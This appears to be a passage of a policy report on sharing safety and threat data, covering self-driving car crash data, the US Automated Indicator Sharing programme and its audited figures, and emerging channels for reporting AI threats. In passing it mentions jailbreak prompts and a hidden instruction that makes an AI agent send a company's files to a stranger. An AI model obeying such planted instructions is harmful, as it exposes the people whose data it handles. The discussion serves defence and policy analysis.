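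Waymo has also released sensor recordings and a simulator for researchers. Such releases help people build and test driving software, but Sandhaus and colleagues cite reviews that found the datasets companies share consist mostly of everyday driving, which reveals much less about where a system fails than crashes do. Companies have published crash statistics but mostly keep detailed crash recordings private.

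### Proposals in Congress

Two bills would require companies to disclose more. One of them, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, introduced by Representative Bob Latta, would set up a National Automated Vehicle Safety Data Repository. Under the draft described in Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers would send the repository data on serious crashes. According to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, they would also have to report the miles driven with the automated driving system on, which would make it possible to calculate a basic crash rate for each company.

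The bill's supporters include Tesla, which had stayed out of AV TEST. Tesla told Fox News that the bill would create a clear national framework for deploying autonomous vehicles. That suggests companies may accept compulsory reporting in exchange for one set of federal rules and less regulation by states. In February 2026 a House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, had withdrawn her support and voted against it, and that critics' concerns included insufficient data and the limits on states. The bill authorises no new funding, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review HR 7390 Introduced SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), so NHTSA would have to pay for the repository out of its existing budget.

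According to Congress.wiki, the AV Safety Data Act would go into more detail, with monthly reports of mileage by model, software version, road type and location, as well as certain injury crashes and every unplanned stop. Mileage for each software version would let analysts check whether an update had made cars safer. Unplanned stops matter because a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine can cause harm without a crash.

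Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the next Congress begins in early January 2027. NHTSA separately plans to make its order a permanent regulation. Neither bill, as these summaries describe it, would require sensor recordings or the software's log.

### Testing the remedies

Sandhaus and colleagues propose that companies share descriptions of dangerous situations instead of the data they recorded. The company in the earlier example would describe the road layout, the hedge, the rain, the car's speed and the cyclist's path. Other companies would rebuild the scene in a simulator and test their own software in it. They would learn about the hazard without seeing the first company's sensors, labels or code.

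Simulated tests based on real crashes work best when the danger lies in how people and vehicles move, and less well when the software failed to recognise something. For example, one company's car might hit a cyclist that its software mistook for part of a hedge. The simulated cyclist might have a clearer outline, so every company's software could pass the test, including that company's.

The choice of scenes can also reveal a company's weaknesses. An independent third party could reduce this risk by pooling the scenes and removing company names. If ten companies each contributed 50 scenes, each would receive 450 new ones without knowing which competitor had struggled with them. Companies might submit only scenes showing problems they had already solved, but these would still help competitors that hadn't solved them.

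Regulators could use the same pool of scenes as a safety test. Sandhaus and colleagues expect companies to take part because they want to influence the standards used to judge them. The same motive could lead each company to argue for scenes its own cars handle well. The third party would also have to keep some scenes secret, or developers could tune their software to pass them.

University researchers could act as intermediaries. Several participants said they would be more willing to share data with academics, who could improve a company's reputation and would not compete with it. Sandhaus and colleagues want universities to refuse any agreement that does not let them publish enough data for others to repeat the work, but competitors would then see the data too. In PARTS, by contrast, the intermediary keeps the records and publishes only agreed results. Universities that insist on open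 data will probably receive fewer records, or less sensitive ones.

Payment could cover the costs of finding and labelling events, which would matter most to small companies. To make up for a lost competitive advantage, it would have to be far larger than those costs. A funder that paid by the record might also receive thousands of easy cases and few of the rare ones it needed. Public money would probably buy the most if spent on records that have lost most of their commercial value, such as those from retired software or from companies that have shut down. A public funder could try to buy the archive of a company like Argo AI, a self-driving venture that had closed by the time of the interviews.

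Sandhaus and colleagues also recommend requiring companies to share knowledge essential to public safety, but not design secrets. The federal order already makes a similar distinction, but it lets companies keep the account of the crash confidential. A better rule might make public what happened on the road and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, while keeping the software's internal log confidential. Competitors would learn some of a company's weaknesses, but every company would be exposed in the same way.

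Lawmakers would have to define a near crash themselves, because each company keeps its own definition secret. They could require a record whenever a car brakes harder than a set limit to avoid another road user. If self-driving fleets drove 200 million miles a year and braked that hard once every 2,000 miles, they would produce 100,000 records a year. At NHTSA's estimate of two hours each, those records would take 200,000 hours, more than ten times what the whole order requires now. Such a rule would be practical only if the cars compiled and sent the records automatically.

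## Automated sharing of cyber threat data in the United States

Signs of a computer attack are easier to share than recordings of a self-driving car's crash, because a malicious internet address or the fingerprint of an infected file describes the attacker and reveals little to competitors about the sender's products. Since 2016 the US government has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service through which companies and public bodies exchange such signs automatically, with no obligation to join or contribute.

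The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave contributors broad legal protection and required inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, to report on the results every two years. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is therefore unusually good evidence of how much companies share once a law has dealt with most of their legal fears. Business groups told Congress in November 2026 that AI threats made renewing the Act urgent (Geller 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). The AI-ISAC, a proposed centre for exchanging AI threat reports, would need similar legal protection.

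### From one company's log to another's firewall

To join AIS, a company signs an agreement and sets up a server that links its security equipment to the service. Suppose a retailer's log shows that one internet address keeps checking whether its website lacks a recent security fix. DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives a similar case as an example of a cyber threat indicator, the kind of technical sign that the Act lets companies share. The retailer's warning then goes through five steps:

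1. The retailer removes any personal information that it knows has nothing to do with the threat, such as the names of customers who visited the site at the same time.
2. Its software writes the address into a standard format, STIX, and sends the file under a companion standard, TAXII. Other participants' computers can read the file without human help because they use the same fields.
3. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that runs AIS, scans the file for personal information. A person reviews it only if the scan finds something.
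4. CISA hides the retailer's identity, adds a score that gives its own opinion of the indicator, and sends the file to participants.
5. A bank's server receives the file, and the bank's firewall can start blocking the address.

CISA distributes indicators through three collections: one for federal agencies, a public one for all participants, and a much smaller one for companies that have signed a closer partnership agreement. Companies can also submit indicators by email, through a web form or through an ISAC.

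Some indicators come from classified sources. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) describes how analysts remove the classified details and enter the rest by hand. The background often stays classified, so a company may receive an address to block without learning who uses it or why it is dangerous.

### What the Act protects

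The Act addresses four of the fears that discourage companies from sharing safety data. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes the first three protections, and the law firm Hunton (2026) lists the fourth:

| What a company fears | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Protection from liability for monitoring systems and sharing indicators under the Act's rules |
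| Antitrust cases | An exemption for competitors that exchange threat information |
| Publicity | An exemption from federal and state disclosure laws |
| Regulators | Limits on how regulators may use what the company shares |

These protections apply only if the material is an indicator or a defensive measure (such as a rule that blocks an attack), the company shares it for a cybersecurity purpose, and the company has removed any unrelated personal information that it knew about. Sharing that doesn't meet all three conditions may still be legal, but the Act does not protect it.

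The Act does not mention AI, so whether it protects a report of an AI threat depends on whether the threat fits its general definitions. A hidden instruction that makes an AI agent send a company's files to a stranger would probably qualify, because it threatens the confidentiality of information on a computer system. A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen probably would not, because it does not harm anyone's system or data. The definition of a threat also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, as much chatbot misuse does.

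AIS resembles the case in the earlier five-firm example where a law removes the legal burden of sharing. It charges no fee, and the Act removes much of the legal risk, but companies still have to prepare the indicators they share. A company that doesn't can still receive what others contribute, because AIS has no reciprocity rule like the one Kolt and colleagues proposed.

### Growth without context

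DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives yearly figures for participants and for what they shared. The last column includes defensive measures as well as indicators:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4,407,831 |
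| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10,281,582 |

Participation and the volume of shared data grew until 2020, but auditors had doubts from the start. In 2017 they found that DHS had emphasised speed and volume, and that its system did not supply the quality or background information defenders needed. In 2020 they reported the same problem and attributed it to a shortage of staff, delays in technical standards and the small number of participants who shared data in return.

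A hospital that receives only an address cannot tell whether the attacker targets hospitals, whether the attack is still under way, or what to look for if the attacker is already inside its network. In interviews for the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), federal and private participants said most indicators lacked the context they needed to act.

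The same audit casts doubt on the 2020 peak in the table. CISA said that the number of indicators had risen by more than 162% between 2019 and 2020 and credited its outreach to other agencies, but it could not confirm the figures when the auditors asked. Any decline measured from 2020 therefore relies on an unverified number.

### The fall of 2021 and 2022

The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators fell by 93%. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the inspector general traced the fall in volume largely to one federal agency, which had stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system into AIS. Neither the auditors nor CISA named the agency.

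The auditors also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data. FedScoop noted that the Act requires the secretary of homeland security to promote sharing, so CISA had not done something Congress asked for.

The missing agency had supplied about 9 million indicators. If it supplied them all in 2021, its departure accounts for nearly the whole drop of 9.1 million the following year, but it doesn't explain why more than 150 other participants left. Weak outreach is a better explanation for those departures, most of which happened a year before the volume fell. CISA also retired the first version of AIS in May 2023, and some participants may have left rather than move to the new one.

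Participation and the volume of data shared fell mostly in different years, so anyone tracking only one of them would have misjudged when the service was in trouble. In 2021 the service lost half its participants but only 18% of its volume, while in 2022 it lost a tenth of its participants and 92% of its volume.

The inspectors general's joint report on 2021 and 2022, as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, found that sharing "has improved over the past two years". That finding covers every channel that agencies use, including AIS, email, briefings and a top-secret system. Even so, it fits poorly with the collapse of AIS, the main automated channel between government and industry, and an observer who relied on it might have missed that collapse.

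### The recovery that came from one company

In 2024 the number of indicators rose almost tenfold, from about 1 million to more than 10 million. Most of the increase came from a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March of that year. It supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. The auditors' counts for each collection make it possible to estimate what everyone else gave:

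| | Public | Federal | Closer partnership | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, all contributors | 513,915 | 524,899 | 13,782 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024, all contributors | 4,955,678 | 5,319,753 | 6,151 | 10,281,582 |
| 2024, the new platform | 4.41 million | 4.42 million | None reported | 8.83 million |
| 2024, everyone else | 545,000 | 904,000 | 6,000 | 1.46 million |

The platform therefore supplied about 86% of the total. Contributions from all other contributors rose by about 38%, far less than the tenfold rise in the total. In the public collection, the one that companies outside government can use, other contributors' submissions grew by only about 6%.

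Even the total probably overstates the number of distinct indicators, because CISA adds the three collections together and the platform contributed almost the same number to the public and federal collections. If these are mostly the same indicators, CISA counted them twice, and the true number was closer to 5 million than to 10 million.

The number of indicators shared through the programme was much steadier if the largest contributor is excluded. Assuming the departing federal agency supplied its 9 million indicators in 2021, everyone else supplied about 0.9 million that year, 0.8 million in 2022, 1.1 million in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024. Over the same four years, the total fell by 92% and then recovered completely, depending mainly on whether one very large contributor was connected.

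Volume is also a misleading measure of efficiency. CISA told the auditors that AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. If it cost the same in both years, the cost per indicator fell from about $11 in 2023 to about $1.20 in 2024, even though CISA had not become better at running the service. Without the platform's contributions, the 2024 figure would have been about $8.

The platform passes on indicators that its customers contribute, so its 86% may come from many organisations, whereas a carmaker in PARTS supplies data only on its own vehicles. But one company's decision could still cut off all those organisations' indicators. The DHS Office of Inspector General called this dependence on a single partner a potential overreliance and found that CISA had not done enough to recruit others. CISA was developing a strategy to attract participants and measure the quality of what they share.

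### What recipients did with the indicators

CISA made nearly ten times as much AIS data available to every participating agency in 2024 as in 2023. An increase that large should have shown up in the amount agencies received, but the Departments of Energy and Justice together took in only about 9% more. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) gives counts for these and a few other agencies. The Department of Energy received 180,790 indicators and defensive measures in 2023 and 274,972 in 2024. The Department of Justice's figure fell from 184,310 to 123,172, although the second number may leave out defensive measures.

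Other agencies made less use of the service or did not measure their use. The Department of Commerce received indicators but did not count them. The Treasury's security centre chose not to connect to AIS and instead got CISA's indicators through AlienVault, a commercial service that combines many sources. AIS data therefore reaches more organisations than those on its list of participants. *Cybersecurity* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, notes that CISA had agreements with 15 threat intelligence companies to help agencies use the data.

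Among the agencies that did use indicators, the Department of Justice turned them into detection rules, which raise an alarm when a listed address or file appears on its network. Treasury analysts used them to search old records for signs of earlier intrusions. Such searches can be valuable even when a warning comes late, because intruders may stay in a network for months.

Late warnings are much less useful for blocking an attack. Attackers can abandon an internet address in a day, and its next owner may be a harmless business. The Treasury's security centre said information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active. Commerce officials said many AIS indicators had too little context to show whether they were still relevant.

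More indicators can make this problem worse. Suppose a hospital's firewall can hold 50,000 blocked addresses and AIS supplies 500,000 a year. If AIS supplies 5 million instead, the hospital has ten times as many to sort through for the same 50,000 places. If each record included a date and a target industry, the hospital could pick the most relevant ones automatically. Without those details, it may ignore the feed. CISA officials told auditors that recipients had more trouble with filtering than with volume, and that some avoided uncategorised data altogether. CISA's opinion score is an attempt to make filtering easier.

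After eight years, the government could count the indicators it had sent through AIS but not the attacks they had prevented, because CISA did not design the service to record whether recipients use an indicator or find it useful. The DHS auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, all from the private sector. Those they interviewed found AIS useful and effective, but satisfied users may have been more willing to answer.

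### The fears that remained

Companies still worry about legal trouble, even though Congress wrote the Act largely to remove that worry. The Department of Justice told the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General that some companies expect cooperation with law enforcement to bring business and regulatory consequences. Some also fear antitrust problems, although the Act explicitly rules these out for sharing that follows its terms.

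The record gives little support to these fears. Senior prosecutors could not recall the government using information shared under the Act as evidence in a criminal case, although the department does not track this. The inspectors general also found no known harm to anyone's privacy in 2023 and 2024. Either many companies do not know about this record, or their lawyers do not think it reliably predicts what a future administration will do.

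CISA officials said that federal agencies were also reluctant to contribute to the public collection, even though they have no antitrust case or shareholder lawsuit to fear. Some did not want to spend staff time preparing indicators for outsiders, and others thought they had nothing original to offer. The same reasons probably keep many companies from contributing. Legal protection addresses neither, so improving it would be unlikely to bring AIS back to 300 participants on its own.

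### Sharing outside AIS

Defenders of the Act reply that AIS is a poor measure of what the law achieves. The Act also protects companies that share with each other, and *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the national security think tank CNAS, treats this sharing among peers as part of the law's purpose. On this view, the most valuable exchanges happen in private groups, where members know each other and can ask questions. An analyst at one bank can call a colleague at another and explain what the attacker did after getting in, which a machine-readable file seldom includes.

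Government has comparable channels. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, runs a partnership called Under Advisement with private companies. The Department of Energy collects indicators from devices at the edges of participating companies' networks, and in May 2024 the Treasury launched a feed that combines several sources for financial institutions. These programmes serve narrower groups than AIS, so their operators can choose information that suits the recipients. GAO concluded that policies and actions under the Act had improved sharing between government and others.

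The argument is plausible, and the complaints about context support it. But outsiders can't test it as they can test claims about AIS, because private groups do not publish audited counts of what their members share. The best available test is what happened to private sharing when the Act's protections lapsed.

### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress originally passed the Act for ten years. Since that period ended, it has let the law expire twice and extended it three times:

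| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| Until 30 January 2026 | First extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| Until 30 September 2026 | Second extension |
| Until 11 December 2026 | Third extension |

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), companies could still legally share information with the government after the Act lapsed in September 2025, but only information shared before the lapse kept the Act's protections. AIS could also keep running, because DHS had begun building it under other powers before the Act passed.

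The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might share less if the cyber information-sharing law expired, and that the market for some cybersecurity services could collapse. There is little sign of this so far. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange threat data. He has not seen much change in sharing despite the lack of a long-term extension, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

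His observation could mean that companies share for their own reasons and need the law less than its supporters believe, but the lapses were short and companies had grounds to expect a renewal. Congress backdated the second extension to the original expiry, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), which reduced the risk for companies that had kept sharing in October 2025. Daniel's members are also security companies, which trade in threat data and have more reason to keep sharing than a hospital or water utility does.

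A long-term renewal has wide support but has been stuck in the Senate. The House passed a defence bill in July 2026 that would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 industry groups asked negotiators to keep that provision. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insisted that any long renewal also bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict what users say, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The dispute has almost nothing to do with cyber threat data, but it has left companies unsure whether protection will last beyond the next few months.

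That uncertainty affects AI developers too. GAO reported in November 2026 that experts saw doubts about liability as a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily. A company can start or stop sharing malicious addresses within a few weeks, but building a system to report attacks on AI models takes longer, and a legal department may be unwilling to approve the work under a law that expires in weeks.

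Congress has decided that voluntary sharing cannot meet all of the government's needs, and in 2022 it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires certain organisations to report cyber incidents and ransom payments. AIS is meant to spread warnings before an attack succeeds, while the newer law gives the government information about attacks after they happen. The mandatory system has also had delays. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, which was still under review at the White House in November 2026.

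The Trump administration has continued to favour voluntary sharing. On 7 December 2026, four days before the Act was due to expire, the White House told regulators to review their policies and find ways to encourage companies to share more threat information, as Geller (2026) reported in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. The next day the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the Act again, according to Matishak (2026) in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*. Democrats will control the Senate from January, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan to replace Paul as the committee's chair.

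## Sharing AI security threats between developers and government

Automated Indicator Sharing carries internet addresses and file fingerprints, but many AI threats can't be recorded as either. A developer might want to report a prompt that makes chatbots ignore their safeguards, a gang that used the developer's model to write ransomware, or a flaw that the model found in another company's web browser. Other developers can test their own models with the prompt, the gang's likely targets need a warning, and only the browser's maker can fix the flaw. Since January 2025 the US government has announced three channels for reporting AI threats, and leading developers have built a fourth among themselves.

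### A playbook and a proposed centre

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in the last days of the Biden administration. It explains how companies can voluntarily report AI security incidents and what the agency may do with the reports. According to CISA, about 150 AI specialists from government, industry and international partners helped shape it in two exercises. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* reported that Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors.

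The playbook's checklists, one for attacks under way and another for new vulnerabilities, can prompt senders to include the context that AIS indicators lacked. The playbook couldn't protect a company from a lawsuit or make an agency reply, so it relied on trust between the people involved. Officials and executives told Axios that they had spent three and a half years building that trust, but CISA's director and other senior officials were due to leave within days. Alex Levinson, head of security at Scale AI, which hosted one of the exercises, said the company would keep sharing with its partners even if the new administration dismantled the programme.

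In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security to work with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set up a permanent organisation, the AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. AI companies would probably use it to exchange threat reports and brief the government, which could then warn other businesses.

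Six months later, the AI-ISAC was still in development. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said in February 2026 that a "pre-decisional memo" was going through the agencies and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that the government didn't want to copy something the private sector already had. Andersen also hoped to design the center well enough that companies wouldn't later feel they needed a parallel group, though the leading developers had already been running one for almost a year.

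### Gold Eagle

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which set up voluntary review of new models, also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws. The administration launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July. It brings together AI developers, open-source software projects and companies that run essential services such as banks, hospitals and power networks.

AI models now find software flaws faster than people can check and repair them. Gold Eagle receives reports of these flaws, confirms that the flaws are real and removes duplicates. It then sends the reports to the software's makers through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA already used for this purpose, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

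Merging duplicate reports could save a lot of work. Suppose ten companies scan the same free software library with similar AI models. Each finds the same 40 flaws, plus five that no other company finds. The volunteers who maintain the library receive 450 reports about 90 distinct flaws. If they can check ten reports a week, they need 45 weeks to check them all, or nine weeks if someone has merged the duplicates.

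The White House (2026) announced that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities, but did not say how many. Any figure would need explaining, because the ten companies in the example could count as either 450 contributions or 90. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

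AI developers risk little by contributing to Gold Eagle because they mostly report flaws in other companies' software, while an electricity company that reports a flaw in its own systems risks more. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that getting industry to take part could be one of the programme's biggest challenges. The White House set up Gold Eagle under existing legal powers and with existing resources, so contributors get no new protection from lawsuits.

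Contributors also have to trust the government with a list of unrepaired flaws, which would be valuable to any attacker who stole it. When Gold Eagle started, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which helped to set up the programme, defends American networks and spies on foreign ones. Contributors might reasonably ask whether the agency could delay a repair so that it could exploit the flaw.

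Gold Eagle's stated purpose does not cover misuse of the AI models themselves. A developer that finds people using its chatbot to plan a biological attack would have to report that somewhere else.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers share more sensitive information with each other. In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about risks from frontier AI. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories, which differ in what they could reveal about the sender:

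| Category | Examples | What a competitor might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in models | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data | Where the sender's safeguards fail |
| Threats to models | Likely attackers, methods of attack, cyber threat indicators | Who is attacking the sender, and how |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons, cyberattacks, acting autonomously | What the sender's next model may be able to do |

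Threat information is the most similar to the material in AIS and is probably the easiest to share. Jailbreak reports are more revealing, but a technique that works on one company's model may work on another's, so each member has a reason to want the others' reports. A warning about a dangerous capability could reveal to competitors how far an unreleased model has advanced.

The agreement limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company could train its model to resist a jailbreak it learned about this way, but could not use the same material to make the model better at sales. Such limits are hard to enforce because an engineer who has seen how a competitor's filter failed can't forget it when designing a product.

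Before the agreement, the Forum handled reports more informally. It helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse. The Forum has since built a confidential system for exchanging reports, with legal terms to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Members have used the system to share security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026). The Forum has also used the agreement to develop test datasets of "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about biology or computer security that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

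The February update does not give the number of reports or identify the members that contributed. One company could therefore have supplied most of the material, as a single platform did in AIS.

The agreement does not include governments so far. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring what it could appropriately share with them. Its members can brief officials separately. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee that many developers already have voluntary channels to the government, including through CAISI. Separate briefings give officials a less complete picture than a shared pool of information would. If three developers discover the same jailbreak and only one mentions it to CAISI, officials may think an industry-wide problem affects only that company.

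Public accounts of the four channels give no volume for any of them:

| Channel | Material | Status | Reports received |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's playbook | Attacks on AI systems and flaws in them | Published January 2025 | No figure |
| AI-ISAC | AI threats to essential services | Undecided in February 2026 | None, as it had not opened |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws found by AI | Taking reports since July 2026 | No figure |
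| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | In use among six companies | No figure |

### Telling the government directly

The most consequential known disclosure of 2026 does not seem to have gone through any of these channels. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and then consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

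The public first learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed findings affecting some cryptography now in use. The three bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Three days later, the companies confirmed that the discoveries were theirs and said they posed no immediate threat to the public.

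Neither the companies nor the government named the affected algorithms or said whether the flaws break them completely or only weaken the mathematics behind them. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Without the dates, outsiders can't check how promptly the companies told the government.

Keeping the research secret led to speculation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes a week of increasingly dire claims, including that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Anthropic had also recently published work on theoretical weaknesses in two of the newer "post-quantum" algorithms, designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had to explain that this work was unrelated to their new findings, which did not affect the US post-quantum standards.

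Defenders could still act without the details, because the government advised everyone to move to the post-quantum standards sooner. Both companies brought their own moves forward to the first half of 2027. But organisations can't replace everything at once, and the missing details would help them decide what to replace first. Suppose a bank has 200 systems, 40 of which use an affected algorithm, and can convert ten a month. It could convert those 40 in four months if it knew which they were, but if it chose systems at random, it would probably not reach the last of them until the twentieth month. However, naming the algorithm would also help attackers see where to look, and the companies pointed out that laboratories outside America are doing such research too.

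Anthropic and OpenAI did not need a standing programme because the situation was unusually simple. Two companies had one kind of finding, its importance was obvious, and the NSA had the expertise to assess it. Both companies already worked with the government on model testing. They were also reporting weaknesses in mathematics that, by their account, had always existed, so neither had to admit that its product had failed.

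Few AI threats are simple enough to handle through direct disclosure alone. A small developer may not know whom to contact, and an official who receives one report of an unusual jailbreak can't tell whether it matters without seeing similar reports from elsewhere. Direct disclosure also leaves a few companies and officials to decide when everyone else finds out.

### Antitrust

Anthropic and OpenAI, which are close competitors, issued a joint statement and set the same target date for changing their cryptography. Neither step harms customers, but the companies also announced that both were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, which restricts what customers can do. This raises no antitrust problem if each company decided it alone. If they decided it together, someone could call it an agreement between competitors to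 limit their products, although the security reason would be a strong defence.

That worry became more concrete on 18 September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs treat public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders as an illegal agreement.

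The suit does not concern threat reports, and exchanging a jailbreak is very different from agreeing to slow down, but the first can lead to the second. Suppose three developers learn that the same prompt gets weapons advice from all their models. If each fixes its own model, competition is unaffected. If they also agree not to release new models until all three have finished, they delay products for customers. That agreement may be the safest course, but it is also the kind that draws the most antitrust scrutiny.

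Companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Meserole also asked for guidance on both antitrust and export controls.

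Guidance would be quicker to produce than a law and less likely to shelter agreements about prices or release dates. But it binds only the regulators who issue it, not private customers like the plaintiffs in September. An exemption would better protect a company worried about that kind of suit, because courts would have to apply it. Congress could limit the exemption to the weaknesses and threats that Forum members already exchange, and exclude agreements about when to release a model. The 2015 Act already provides a similar exemption for cyber threat information, but its definitions leave out much AI misuse.

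### Confidentiality and the question of who leads

Companies also want to know who will see what they tell officials. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, created in 2006, let them discuss weaknesses with officials and each other in private, because its meetings were exempt from the law that generally requires federal advisory committees to meet in public. The Department of Homeland Security ended the council in 2025. In February 2026 CISA was still developing a replacement, which Andersen said would allow working groups on particular topics and deal with cybersecurity more explicitly than the old council.

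The council protected private discussion more than it protected companies from lawsuits, but losing that privacy can increase the risk of lawsuits because plaintiffs can use what becomes public. Meserole asked Congress to clarify when the public could obtain information that companies had given agencies voluntarily. The Forum also warns against sharing schemes that trigger a duty to report. A developer might tell competitors about an ambiguous event as a precaution and unintentionally start a legal deadline for reporting it. If that happened often, companies would share only what they were sure was harmless.

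A change of political control in Congress adds to the uncertainty. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight. It advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The advice is sensible, but a company that follows it will probably send fewer candid reports and have lawyers edit the rest.

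A company that decides to share has to work out which agency to approach. The AI Action Plan gave Homeland Security the lead on the AI-ISAC. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, the June order put the Treasury in charge of Gold Eagle, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. At launch, the administration had not specified who would run Gold Eagle from day to day. By September, Wiley described the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as managing it jointly.

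In October President Trump added the Super Intelligence Force, a task force meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA had no visible part in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). A developer that finds a new jailbreak could plausibly report it to CISA, CAISI or the task force. The others might not hear about it if the developer told only one, but telling all three would require checking three sets of confidentiality rules.

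### A new centre or the existing ones

IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), opposes a new ISAC for AI. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing or malicious software. Existing centres know their members, already discuss AI threats and can explain what a threat means for a hospital or a bank. The government can already share any intelligence it has about AI threats with them.

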